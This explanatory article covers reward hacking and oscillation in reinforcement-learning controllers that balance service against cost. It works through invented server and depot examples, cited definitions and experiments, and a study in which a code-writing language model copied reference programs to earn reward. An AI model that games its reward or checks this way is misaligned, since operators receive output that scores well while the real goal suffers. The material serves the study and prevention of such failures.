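# Reward hacking and oscillation in reinforcement learning controllers with two objectives

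## Controllers with two goals, and what can go wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest total score. Engineers use it for decisions that must be made again every few seconds or every shift, such as how many servers to keep running, how many drivers to call in, or how to trade yield against cost in a refinery. These systems nearly always have two conflicting goals, good service and low cost. A program trained on a score that combines them can earn a high score while the operator's real goal suffers, which researchers call reward hacking. It can also swing back and forth between running the system cheaply and meeting its service requirements.

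### The control loop

The controller is the program that makes the decisions. At each step it reads the state, a description of the system's current condition, and chooses an action. The system then moves to a new state, partly because of the action and partly because of events the controller can't influence, such as a rush of customers. The controller then receives a reward, a single number that grades the step. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and can be a lookup table, a formula or a neural network. The setup is a Markov decision process when the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Books on reinforcement learning usually call the controller the "agent" and the system the "environment". The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that control engineers call the system the "plant" and use costs instead of rewards.

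Training aims at the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86. At 0, only the reward from the present step counts. Because outcomes depend partly on chance, the policy is trained to increase its expected return.

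In *Reinforcement Learning-based Application Autoscaling in the Cloud*, Garí, Monge and colleagues (2020) name trial-and-error search and delayed reward as the two features that distinguish reinforcement learning. Delay matters a good deal in operations. A depot manager who sends staff home early saves wages tonight but starts tomorrow with a backlog, and a controller that maximized only tonight's reward would send them home early every night.

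An autoscaler, a controller that adds and removes computing capacity as demand changes, shows the loop in full. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, built a simulator of one for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. Every 15 seconds the controller reads six numbers: processor load, memory use, the rate of incoming requests, the error rate, the response time that 95% of requests stay under, and the number of replicas, which are identical running copies of the service. It then adds one or two replicas, removes one or two, or leaves the number alone, within limits of one and ten. The reward for the step is

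r = −(0.01 × replicas + 1.0 × violation),

where "violation" is 1 if the service missed its target in that step and 0 otherwise. One missed step therefore costs as much as running a single replica for 100 steps, or 25 minutes.

A learning algorithm starts with a poor policy, runs it, and uses the rewards to make actions with good consequences more likely. Zhang and colleagues trained each algorithm for 50,000 steps, then froze its policy and tested it on simulated traffic, one hour at a time. Training and deployment are thus separate stages, and a problem in one may not appear in the other.

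### The service target and the bill

The "target" in that reward is called a service-level objective (SLO). Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of the company's book on running large services, defines a service-level indicator as a measurement, such as response time. An SLO is a target for that measurement, such as answering 95% of requests within 200 milliseconds. A service-level agreement (SLA) is a contract with the customer that attaches consequences to a missed objective, typically a rebate or a penalty. Google suggests telling the two apart by asking what happens if the provider misses the target. If there is no explicit consequence, the target is an SLO. Engineers who speak of an "SLA violation" usually mean a missed SLO, not a breach of the contract, which could lead to a court case.

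Even a well-chosen SLO doesn't fully capture what customers care about, so the measured goal differs from the real one before anyone writes a reward. Users feel the delay on their own screens, while the operator may be able to measure it only at the server. Using an average can also widen the gap. Google describes a service whose typical request takes about 50 milliseconds, while one in twenty takes twenty times as long. Operators monitoring the average would miss changes in those slow requests.

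Google also advises against requiring a service to meet its objectives 100% of the time, since this tends to lead to expensive and overly cautious designs. A sensible operator sets an error budget, which is the rate at which the service may miss its objective. If capacity were free, the operator could run every machine all day and would have no control problem. Because capacity costs money, the operator has a second goal of limiting that cost, and must decide how much of the error budget to use and what to save by using it. Garí and colleagues report that cloud scheduling researchers most often optimise the time needed to finish a batch of work, its monetary cost, or a combination of the two. In other settings, the second goal may be to reduce energy use or overtime pay.

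The arithmetic in later sections uses a small invented example. Demand is steady, and in each period the controller runs either four or five servers. Running four servers costs 4 and makes 10% of requests late, while running five costs 5 and makes none late. The contract allows up to 4% of requests to be late on average.

| Policy | Cost per period | Late requests |
|---|---|---|
| Always four servers | 4 | 10% |
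| Always five servers | 5 | 0% |
| Four servers in 40% of periods, five in the rest | 4.6 | 4% |

Running four servers violates the contract. Running five meets it with a margin, and the mixture in the last row uses exactly the whole error budget and saves 0.4 per period. These numbers illustrate the argument and are not measurements from a real controller.

The example leaves out delay, since each period starts afresh. Delay does arise in a delivery depot where the controller acts once per shift. It sees how many parcels are waiting and how many drivers are available, then decides how much overtime to order. Overtime increases the wage bill. Late parcels reduce goodwill and may lead to penalties, and any left undelivered add to the next shift's work.

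### Reward hacking, and two faults that resemble it

The controller trains on a proxy reward, a number that stands in for what the operator wants, which researchers call the true reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) informally describe reward hacking as what happens when optimising an imperfect proxy "leads to poor performance according to the true reward function". Their example is a boat in a racing game that circles to collect bonus items instead of following the track. They call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return, a condition so strict that hardly any useful proxy meets it.

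*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) makes "poor performance" precise by comparing it with a base policy, some reasonable existing way of running the system. The proxy must correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. The correlation requirement excludes rewards that were never sensible, such as the true reward with its sign flipped. Training on that reward would also ruin the outcome, but nobody would call it reward hacking. The comparison with the base policy excludes mediocre policies that still do at least as well as the base policy.

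Laidlaw and colleagues simulated traffic in which a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers. The true reward is the negative of all vehicles' total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary driving. But when the autonomous cars were trained on speed alone, they learned to block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic flowing freely while the drivers behind them waited indefinitely. The median true reward over five training runs was about −57,400, compared with −2,280 for the base policy, which imitated human driving.

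Something similar can happen in the server example. Let the reward be minus the cost, minus 0.2 for each percentage point of late requests. Five servers then score −5 and four score −6, so training favours five and the operator keeps the contract. Now suppose the controller can also turn requests away, and these don't count as late. If it runs four servers and turns away enough requests to serve the rest on time, it scores −4. This beats −5 however large the penalty for lateness is, because no requests are counted as late. The operator has to start counting refusals or remove the controller's ability to refuse requests.

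A badly chosen weight can make the service equally bad without any such loophole. If the penalty for lateness is lowered from 0.2 to 0.05 per percentage point and the controller cannot refuse requests, four servers score −4.5 and five still score −5. The controller therefore runs four, and 10% of requests are late. The reward includes the right quantities, and its only fault is that the penalty for lateness is too small, so raising the penalty fixes the problem.

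The two definitions treat this second case differently. If 0.2 is the true cost of lateness to the operator, the cheap reward ranks the two fleets in the wrong order, so it is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition. But its correlation with the true reward is −1 under any base policy that uses both fleets, so it does not count as a proxy under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

In more complex systems, it is harder to distinguish reward hacking from a badly chosen weight. Laidlaw and colleagues also studied a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, in which the controller doses insulin. The true reward reflects the patient's health, while the proxy emphasises reducing the cost of insulin. The two correlate under the base policy. Optimising the proxy drove typical glucose levels far outside the healthy range, and the true reward fell from about −72,600 to −599,000. This meets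 their definition of hacking, though an engineer could fairly say that the proxy gave too much weight to insulin cost. In practice, it matters whether a different weight would have been enough to fix the problem.

Failed training is a separate fault that is easily mistaken for hacking in a system with a cost term. One of the six algorithms that Zhang and colleagues tested, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), settled on a single replica in all five training runs, whatever the traffic. It had the lowest bill of all and more than a hundred violations on five of the six traffic patterns. (The counts are hard to interpret exactly, since several exceed the 240 steps in a test run.) The reward formula rules out the explanation that DDPG learned to cut costs at the customers' expense. A step with one replica and a violation earns −1.01, while a step with all ten replicas and no violation earns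 −0.10. Once violations occur in more than 9% of steps, the one-replica policy scores worse on the proxy than the most wasteful compliant policy, which runs all ten replicas without violations.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to a mismatch between DDPG, which outputs continuous numbers, and replicas, which come in whole units. Small changes in the output usually had no effect, so the algorithm had little to learn from. They also say that training may have been too short. In such a case the reward may be adequate, and it is the algorithm that needs fixing. An engineer who finds a bad policy should therefore check its proxy score before rewriting the reward, because reward hacking requires a high proxy score.

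### Two kinds of oscillation

"Oscillation" also covers two different faults, which occur at different stages and on different time scales.

Training oscillation happens while the policy is still changing. In one common approach, violations carry an adjustable penalty weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, which the training procedure raises while the policy breaks the target and lowers while there is slack. These adjustments tend to come late. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the delay makes the multiplier too low and then too high, so training alternates between policies that violate the constraint and policies that are too cautious. In the server example, the policy might switch repeatedly between "always four" and "always five" as training continues.

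Flapping happens after deployment, when a finished policy keeps reversing its own commands, such as by adding a server, removing it, and adding it again. New servers take time to start, and frequent changes can cost more than they save.

Either fault can occur without the other. The policies "always four" and "always five" never change the size of the fleet, so a training run that swings between them may end with a controller that is steady in service but wrong. Training can also converge smoothly on the mixture from the table, in which the controller randomly chooses four servers in 40% of periods and five in the rest. This policy meets the contract, but it changes the size of the fleet in 48% of periods (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), so its cost is 4.6 only if those changes are free.

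These problems have different remedies. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats training as a feedback loop and alters the rule for updating the multiplier, but this does not penalize changes in fleet size. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a study of autoscaling, addresses flapping by adding to the reward a penalty that grows with the size of each scaling action. *Stability-Aware Proactive Autoscaling Using a Double Deep Q-Network in Cloud Computing Environments* (2026) includes controls where the system carries out scaling decisions. A limit there can slow the switching, but if training happened to stop at "always four", 10% of requests would still be late.

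### Where the views part

Researchers disagree about how an operator should state the two goals. The simplest approach is to put a price on each and train on the sum, as Zhang and colleagues did. Others would keep cost and lateness as separate scores, so that the operator can see the possible trade-offs before choosing one. A third approach turns one goal into a limit, for example by finding the cheapest policy that keeps lateness to 4% or less. Reward shaping adds further terms, such as a penalty for switching, to guide the controller towards good behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues start with a controller that the operator already trusts and limit how far training can move away from it.

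## How a two-part reward is exploited

In the server example, the controller that could refuse requests scored high because the reward counted late requests but not refused ones. Other exploits also have specific sources, which an engineer can often spot by reading the formula before training starts. A trained controller may not find a gap in the formula, so the arithmetic showing that an exploit is possible has to be judged separately from the experiments testing whether controllers learn it.

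### Why late orders stay undone

Designers often score service with a yes-or-no flag for whether each order is late. In an invented example, a depot has one crew and three orders. Order A takes 6 hours and is due at hour 6. Order B takes 3 hours and C takes 2, and both are due at hour 7. The day has 8 regular hours, after which each hour of overtime adds a penalty of 2. Each late order adds a single penalty of 10, however late it is. The work takes 11 hours in total, so no sequence finishes all three orders on time.

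| Plan | Late orders | Overtime | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, then C, abandon A | A | none | −10 |
| B, then C, then A | A | 3 hours | −16 |
| Due-date order: A, then B, then C | B and C | 3 hours | −26 |

The plan with the best score never delivers A. Three regular hours remain after B and C, but spending them on A would not improve the score, because A will be late anyway. By the next morning the depot has already incurred the penalty of 10, so work on A would still not improve the score, and it would take hours away from orders that can still meet their deadlines.

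A larger penalty doesn't help. At 100 per late order, abandoning A scores −100 and finishing it in overtime scores −106. A is late in both plans, so both take the same penalty and differ only in overtime. Abandoning A therefore scores higher as long as overtime lowers the score at all. The flag is a different fault from the badly chosen weight in the server example, which a higher penalty did fix.

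A charge for every day that an order stays open does help. With a charge of 7, abandoning A costs 17 on the first day and finishing it costs 16, so the crew stays to finish it. The break-even charge is 6, the cost of three hours' overtime. On a day with no spare regular hours, finishing A would take six hours of overtime, and the break-even charge would be 12. A smaller charge leads to delay rather than abandonment, because the charge recurs daily. At 2 per day and a discount factor of 0.99 per day, leaving A open forever costs 200 in total, so a controller that plans ahead will finish it on a day when that costs less.

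Abandoning A is not a failure of learning, because an exact method for minimising the number of late jobs on one machine does the same. The method, which J. Michael Moore published in 1968, adds jobs to the schedule one at a time, in order of due date. Whenever the job just added would finish late, it removes the longest job scheduled so far. Here A goes in first and finishes at hour 6. B would then finish late, at hour 9, so the method removes A, the longest job. B then finishes at hour 3 and C at hour 5. The removed jobs go to the end in any order, since their order can't change the number of late jobs.

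Moore's problem has a fixed list of jobs, so a job at the end still gets done. A depot receives new orders every morning, so an order at the end of the list may never be reached. A controller that perfectly maximises on-time orders will neglect the late ones, and better training will make it neglect them more reliably.

The same flag appears in rewards for computing systems. In Zhang and colleagues' Kubernetes simulator, the penalty for a missed target is 1 per step, whether the service misses by a millisecond or a minute. During a surge that even ten replicas can't handle, the controller receives that penalty whatever it does, and each replica it removes raises the reward by 0.01. The reward discourages removal only through the chance that a longer backlog will cause more missed steps later.

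In *ReLeaSER*, Handaoui, Dartois and colleagues (2020) trained a controller to decide how much idle capacity a cloud provider should hold back as a safety margin when reselling the rest. The reward is the resale revenue minus a penalty, a percentage of the day's revenue that depends on the number of minutes in violation. Every three-minute step in which customers need more than the provider predicted counts as three minutes of violation, however large the shortage. As long as the percentage stays below 100, a day of constant violation also scores better than a day of selling nothing. On six months of records from three data centres, the controller cut penalties by a factor of 2.7 on average compared with other strategies. But those penalties follow the same formula, so they cannot show whether the remaining shortages had become larger.

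### Ratios, percentiles and utilisation

Service targets are usually ratios, and a controller can improve a ratio by changing its denominator. Suppose 1,000 requests arrive and four servers would answer 100 of them late, which is 10% when the contract allows 4%. If the controller refuses 63 of the requests that would have been late, it accepts 937 and answers 37 late, which is 3.9%. It now meets the contract, although the same 900 customers get an answer on time as before. If automatic health checks counted as requests, the controller could instead add 1,500 quick ones, so that the original 100 late answers would be only 4% of the total.

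The remedy is to divide by something the controller can't influence, such as the number of jobs that arrive. *SQLR* (Ayimba, Casari and Mancuso, 2019) combines an autoscaler with an admission controller that may drop requests. It requires the system to accept at least 99.9% of arriving jobs, so a dropped job counts against the target. The autoscaler's reward includes a small bonus while the share of dropped requests stays within 0.1%, a penalty proportional to any excess, and a charge for each extra machine. The result still depended on how these terms were weighted. When the penalty was small compared with the charge for machines, the autoscaler learned to favour low cost over availability.

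A percentile target, such as answering 95% of requests within 200 milliseconds, puts no limit on how long the other 5% wait. A controller that saves money by neglecting requests will neglect the most expensive ones, and these may come from the same customers every day. Similarly, a depot that delivers 100 parcels a day, five of them to a village two hours away, can meet a 95% target by never driving to the village. Moore's method shows the same bias when it removes the longest job. The operator can add a looser limit that covers nearly all requests, such as 99.9% within two seconds, or set a separate target for each group of customers. A controller can also exploit the averaging period by concentrating its failures in one bad hour.

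For the cost part of the reward, designers often use utilisation, the share of capacity in use, as a stand-in for efficiency. But equipment can be busy without doing useful work. For example, a server can count as fully used even if it spends half its time on requests whose senders have already given up.

Ayimba and colleagues rewarded their admission controller according to the utilisation that followed each decision. Admitting a request to a nearly idle machine earned 0.30, while refusing one at an overloaded machine earned 0.62. At any level of load below the limit, admitting earned more than refusing, so the reward favoured the right immediate choice. But a controller that plans ahead might keep machines overloaded to collect the higher rewards for refusing requests. The trained controller was cautious instead, and refused requests once a machine was more than 45% busy, although the designers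 had aimed for 60%.

*Learning to Remember*, the autoscaling study that penalises large scaling actions, lets the controller choose its own utilisation target. The controller passes this target to Kubernetes' built-in autoscaler and is rewarded for keeping processor use close to it. This avoids a fixed target, which can make the learned controller and the built-in one work against each other. But a controller running a half-idle fleet can set a low target and score well on efficiency. The study checked its reward by changing each weight by 50% in either direction and recalculating the scores of finished runs. Changing the efficiency weight moved the proposed controller's mean reward by 0.230, about half the effect of changing the service weight. The study didn't retrain any controllers, so the check can't show whether different weights would have led to different behaviour.

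### Costs outside the measured boundary

A controller can also raise its reward by worsening something the reward doesn't measure. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 paper describing a cooling simulator, gives a simple example. In its easiest task, the controller sets the number of chillers, the machines that cool a building's water, and nothing limits the temperature, so the best policy is to run none. The designers intended this as a warm-up exercise, but any reward that counts only energy has the same solution.

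In a real building, it is harder to decide which equipment's energy use the reward should count. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live trials by DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane. The reward was the negative of the energy used by the chiller plant, which includes the chillers and cooling towers but not the fans that blow air through the building. One tactic the controller learned was to run the cooling towers harder, which produced colder water and let the chillers work more efficiently, so the plant as a whole used less energy. If the reward had covered only the chillers, the same tactic would have scored well even when the towers used more energy than the chillers saved. Because the reward leaves out the fans, a controller could in principle raise its reward by sending out warmer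 water and making the fans move more air. Luo and colleagues relied on separate comfort limits to constrain the controller.

### Why almost every proxy can be hacked

Closing all these gaps does not guarantee a proxy that is safe to maximise. Two rewards are mutually unhackable if they never rank a pair of policies in opposite order. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this is possible only if one reward gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies identically. Stochastic policies may choose actions at random with any probabilities. A proxy that ranks all policies as the true reward does is no easier to find than the true reward.

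The proof rests on the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum. Let F^π(s,a) be the policy's visit count, the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. The expected return is then

J(π) = Σ R(s,a) · F^π(s,a),

summed over all states and actions. The rewards R are fixed numbers, and the policy affects the result only through its visit counts. Return is therefore linear in the visit counts.

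In the server example, suppose the operator now also penalizes refusals. The penalty is 0.2 for each percentage point of requests refused, the same as for late requests, although a refusal does twice as much damage. Refusing one request in ten lets four servers handle the rest on time.

| Policy | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always five servers | −5 | −5 |
| Always four servers, nothing refused | −6 | −6 |
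| Always four servers, 10% refused | −6 | −8 |
| Half the periods five servers, half four with 10% refused | −5.5 | −6.5 |

The proxy doesn't reverse the true order of any of the three policies that never vary, though it scores two of them as equal when their true rewards differ. It does rank the mixture above a better policy: the mixture scores 0.5 more on the proxy than always running four servers and refusing nothing, but 0.5 less on the true reward.

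The three unvarying policies can be drawn as the corners of a triangle, with every mixture of them a point inside it. Because return is linear, the policies with equal return under a given reward lie on a straight line, and all such lines for that reward are parallel. If the lines of the two rewards run in different directions, then from any interior point there is a direction that raises one return and lowers the other. If the lines are parallel, the returns either rise in the same direction, so the rewards rank all policies identically, or rise in opposite directions, so any change that raises one return lowers the other. A constant reward has no such lines because it gives every policy the same return, so it can't conflict with another reward.

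In the server example, each period starts afresh, so mixing the actions also mixes the visit counts. This isn't true in general. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a hallway, where choosing left or right at every step is very different from picking one direction at the start and keeping to it. But they proved that the argument still works. If a set of policies has volume, meaning that every action probability can vary a little, the resulting set of visit counts also has volume, and the crossing lines conflict there too.

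Considering only policies that come close to the best proxy score, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness, therefore doesn't help, because both sets still have volume and the theorem applies to them. For finite sets, Skalse and colleagues proved that if the policies don't all have the same visit counts, any true reward has a proxy that can't be hacked and is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. One such set, in a system with finitely many states and actions, is the set of all deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. The proof doesn't establish whether the engineer's own proxy is one that can't be hacked.

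They also offer an informal guide, using a house-cleaning robot as an example. A proxy may leave out some rooms as long as the omitted rooms together don't matter more than any single room it includes. If a house has three equally important rooms, rewarding the robot for cleaning two of them is safe, but rewarding it for only one is unsafe because the proxy then ranks that room above the other two combined.

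The theorem has limited bearing on practice, because a single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to reach the worse policy. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition may be too strict and that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked. Experiments are needed to find out how often training reaches a harmful policy.

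### Experiments with flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt reported the first systematic experiments in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They wrote nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards for four simulators, which covered road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained controllers on each proxy and scored them on the true reward. To vary the controllers' capability, they changed the size of the neural networks, the largest of which had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

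In the traffic experiments, a learned policy controls the acceleration of a few cars among many that imitate human drivers. It observes the position and speed of each of its cars and of the cars directly ahead and behind. One road layout is a highway with an on-ramp. The other is a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then to one, with one to four cars controlled by the policy among ten to twenty simulated human drivers. The true objective is short commutes with little acceleration.

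| Proxy | Did larger networks lower the true reward? | Was the change abrupt? |
|---|---|---|
| Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |

The speed proxy gave the clearest result. Small networks learned to merge from the on-ramp, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Large networks stopped their cars on the ramp, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' later experiment. Cars on the highway far outnumbered those on the ramp, so average speed rose even though the average commute got longer. The change came suddenly at a certain network size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. They collected 23 policies trained on this proxy and labelled seven problematic, after leaving out ambiguous cases.

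Besides network size, the precision of the controls and the length of training also affected the true reward. When Pan and colleagues let the cars adjust their acceleration in finer steps, the proxy score stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In Riverraid, longer training first improved both scores and then lowered the true one. An engineer who tests a small prototype can't assume that the results will apply to a larger or longer-trained version.

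Larger networks lowered the true reward for five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases the drop was abrupt. The type of flaw seems to have mattered. The true reward fell for only one of the four proxies that contained the right quantities with the wrong weights, but for four of the five that measured the wrong thing or measured it in too small an area. This fits the depot example, where no choice of weights could rescue order A. But nine proxies are a small sample, and Pan and colleagues designed them to be flawed, so the counts are weak evidence of how often an ordinary engineer's reward would fail.

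In the insulin experiment, whether a controller is exploiting its reward depends on which goal counts as the true one. Pan and colleagues trained on the patient's health risk and treated the expected cost of treatment as the true reward, to represent a patient who can't easily afford insulin. Larger networks reduced the risk but used so much insulin that treatment became more expensive, even with emergency visits counted at $1,350 each. Laidlaw and colleagues' diabetes experiment nearly reverses the roles of the two goals.

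In most cases, hacking occurred even though the proxy and true rewards were clearly positively correlated. The exception was speed in the merging experiment, where the correlation was negative. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation for the same kind of proxy, but they measured it under their base policy, while Pan and colleagues used policies from their own training runs. The correlation depends on the policy under which it is measured, so a correlation found in historical data may not hold once training has changed the policy.

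Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by measuring how far each policy's actions differed from those of a trusted policy. Random guessing ranks a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 50% of the time. Their best detector on the bottleneck scored 88.9%, but the same method scored only 52.7% for the speed proxy on the on-ramp. Every detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one task.

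Later work suggests that limited capability can also lead to hacking. *Kevin* (2025), a study that trained language models to write fast code for graphics processors, found that a small model often copied the reference program it was supposed to improve on. The model could rarely write a correct program of its own, so the copies were probably the only answers that earned a reward, and training reinforced them. A larger model hacked less, but it still optimised trivial operations and left the slow ones unchanged until stricter checks gave such answers a score of zero. Running a depot is a very different task from writing code, but the same explanation applies. If a controller can't meet its target as intended, exploits may be the only successes it can learn from.

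*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025) looked for hacking on a larger scale, in 15,247 training episodes across 15 environments and five algorithms. The frequency of hacking depended significantly on both how closely the reward matched the true objective and how often the controller received any reward. Countermeasures reduced hacking by up to 54.6% in controlled tests, but Shihab warns that they are harder to use in practice, where conditions drift and false alarms cost money. The three application studies, on recommendation, competitive games and robots, were also simulations.

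### Recorded cases in working systems

Documented cases of reward hacking in working server fleets, depots, energy plants or road networks are scarce, and the best-known cases come from research settings. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, most of them told for the first time by the researchers involved. One is the boat race that Skalse and colleagues cite, in which the circling boat scored 20% more on average than human players. In another, controllers in the game StarCraft II that were rewarded for damaging enemy shields let the shields recover so that they could damage them again. Bonus terms in an operational reward can create the same kind of loop. Dharna and colleagues conclude from the boat race that a designer can't judge a reward without also studying the environment, because the boat's exploit depended on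 a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing. The server controller's exploit likewise depended on permission to refuse requests.

Pan and colleagues cite YouTube as a deployed system with a poor proxy, where optimising for watch time harmed user satisfaction. However, that system recommends videos and has no service target to balance against a bill.

The record may be short partly because few such controllers are in use. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) write in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* that researchers have studied reinforcement learning for managing computing services for more than a decade, yet companies don't use it in production at scale. They list the use of service-level objectives as proxy rewards among the conditions that could make learned controllers fail, but they did not test this condition. Their experiments covered delayed measurements,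 changed workloads and corrupted inputs.

The cooling trials are among the better-documented live deployments. Luo and colleagues alternated daily between their controller and Trane's rule-based one for three months at each of two sites, and measured energy savings of about 9% and 13%. The learned controller, which had 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on future sensor readings, kept to its limits about as often as the rule-based one. Facility managers could easily recognise a violation but found it very hard to list every possible one in advance, so the constraints could miss an exploit. The specification errors that Luo and colleagues describe, however, were constraints so tight that they sometimes left the controller with no permitted action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes these trials as two live field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout, so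 they can't establish how often hacking would occur in years of routine use.

Operators may also fail to notice an exploit because they often monitor the same numbers they put into the reward. In the invented depot, the daily report would show one late order on the first day and none after that if later orders went out on time. Only a separate list of open orders or a call from the customer would reveal that A had never left the building.

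## One weighted reward, or objectives kept apart

Even if a reward measures cost and service accurately, someone has to decide how much extra cost better service is worth. A designer can decide this before training by fixing a weight, or keep the two scores separate and let a person choose among the trained policies.

### The weight as a price

A single reward makes most sense when both quantities are already measured in money. Suppose that in the server example each server costs $1 per period, 1,000 requests arrive per period, and the contract requires a $0.02 refund for each late one. With four servers, 100 requests are late, so the operator pays $4 for servers and $2 in refunds. Five servers cost $5 and lead to no refunds. The reward can be the negative of the total bill, and the designer doesn't have to guess the weight on lateness because the contract sets it.

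A single reward also lets engineers use any standard algorithm and swap one for another without changing the reward, as Zhang and colleagues did with their six. *Reward 2022* (2022), a set of lecture slides from McGill University, quotes a more general argument, the "reward hypothesis", which holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, went further and proposed that intelligence serves to maximise reward. They argue that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. In their view, methods designed for several objectives solve special cases that a general method would also solve.

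Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a single reward is the special case, because a method that handles any number of rewards can also handle one. Their dispute is mainly about how to build general intelligence, whereas an operator needs to know which policies a weighted sum can produce and where the weights come from.

Recent autoscaling papers show how routinely researchers combine objectives into one score. Mampage, Karunasekera and Buyya (2025), in *A deep reinforcement learning based algorithm for time and cost optimized scaling*, trained a controller for a service that runs customers' code on demand. Its reward is

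r = −(β × service + (1 − β) × cost),

where "service" combines response delay with failed requests, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that the provider chooses. Shahab Samani and Stadler (2023), in *A Framework for dynamically meeting performance objectives on a service mesh*, began with a limit: handle as many requests as possible while keeping each service's delay below a target. For training they turned this into one score, which multiplies each service's throughput by a smooth factor and adds the results. *Learning to Remember* adds four terms, with weights of 0.55 for response time, 0.25 for processor efficiency, 0.12 for successful requests and 0.08 for stability.

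The weights in these papers are not prices. Mampage and colleagues come closest, since they calculate cost from hourly machine prices between $0.048 and $0.3392. But they then rescale delay, failures and cost by the lowest and highest values observed in earlier runs, to stop any one of them from dominating training. The dollar value implied by β therefore depends on those ranges. As an invented example, if β is 0.5, cost varies by $2 and failures vary by 10 percentage points, then one point of failures counts as much as $0.20. On a larger system where cost varies by $6 and failures still vary by 10 points, one point counts as much as $0.60 under the same β, even though no customer has asked for better service.

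An engineer can also convert a weight back into a price. In Zhang and colleagues' reward, one missed 15-second step is penalized as much as running a replica for 25 minutes. If each replica had its own machine, rented at $0.0848 an hour (one of the prices Mampage and colleagues list), a missed step would be priced at about 3.5 cents. A manager can judge whether 3.5 cents is too little more easily than whether 0.01 and 1.0 are sensible weights.

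Real prices leave some questions open. Garí and colleagues describe "spot" machines, which cost up to 90% less than ordinary rented ones but can be taken back by the provider without warning. The price of a server-hour therefore depends on how the operator rents it, and may change after training. The refund an operator pays for a late request also leaves out the revenue lost when customers cancel their contracts the following year.

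### What no weight can select

The server example shows what a weighted sum can't do even when every measurement is exact. Write the reward as

r = −(servers) − w × (late fraction).

Always running four servers scores −4 − 0.1w, and always running five scores −5, so the two are equal at w = 10. Below 10, the controller always runs four servers and 10% of requests are late. Above 10, it always runs five and none are late. The contract allows 4% to be late, but no weight makes a policy that uses this allowance the single best one. At w = 10, every mix of the two fleet sizes scores −5, so the reward does not steer training toward the mix that gives 4%.

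A third choice is for the operator to run four servers and rent a small extra machine. We assume this costs 4.7 and makes 4% of requests late. The last three columns show the total that the controller is meant to minimise, cost plus w times the late fraction.

| Fixed policy | Cost | Late | Total at w = 5 | Total at w = 10 | Total at w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four servers | 4 | 10% | 4.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
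| Four servers and a small machine | 4.7 | 4% | 4.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Five servers | 5 | 0% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

No choice of weights gives the small machine the lowest total, but it is the cheapest of the three fixed policies that meet the contract's 4% limit. Five servers also comply but cost 0.3 more.

We can see why by plotting each fixed policy as a dot, with cost on one axis and lateness on the other, and stretching a rubber band around the dots. The area inside the band is the convex hull. Outcomes with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and the weight sets the line's slope. Minimising the total means sliding the line towards low cost and low lateness until it is about to leave the hull. It then touches a single corner, or a whole edge if two corners tie. The edge between four and five servers passes through 4% late at a cost of 4.6. The small machine, at 4.7, lies just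 inside that edge, so the line always passes it before reaching the best corner. If the machine cost 0.5 instead of 0.7, its dot would become a corner, and it would have the lowest total for weights between about 8.3 and 12.5.

The same geometry holds in systems with many states. Each deterministic policy has a long-run cost and a long-run lateness, which can be plotted as a point. Return is linear in the visit counts, so randomising among policies fills in the convex hull of these points but adds no new corners. For any fixed weight, some deterministic policy at a corner is at least as good as every other policy. Changing the weight moves the controller from one corner to another, sometimes with a large jump in service.

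All three policies in the table are on the Pareto frontier of fixed policies, meaning that no fixed policy does better than any of them on one objective without doing worse on the other. Vamplew and colleagues point out that, in general, no linear weighting favours a solution in a concave part of the frontier. The small machine lies in such a part.

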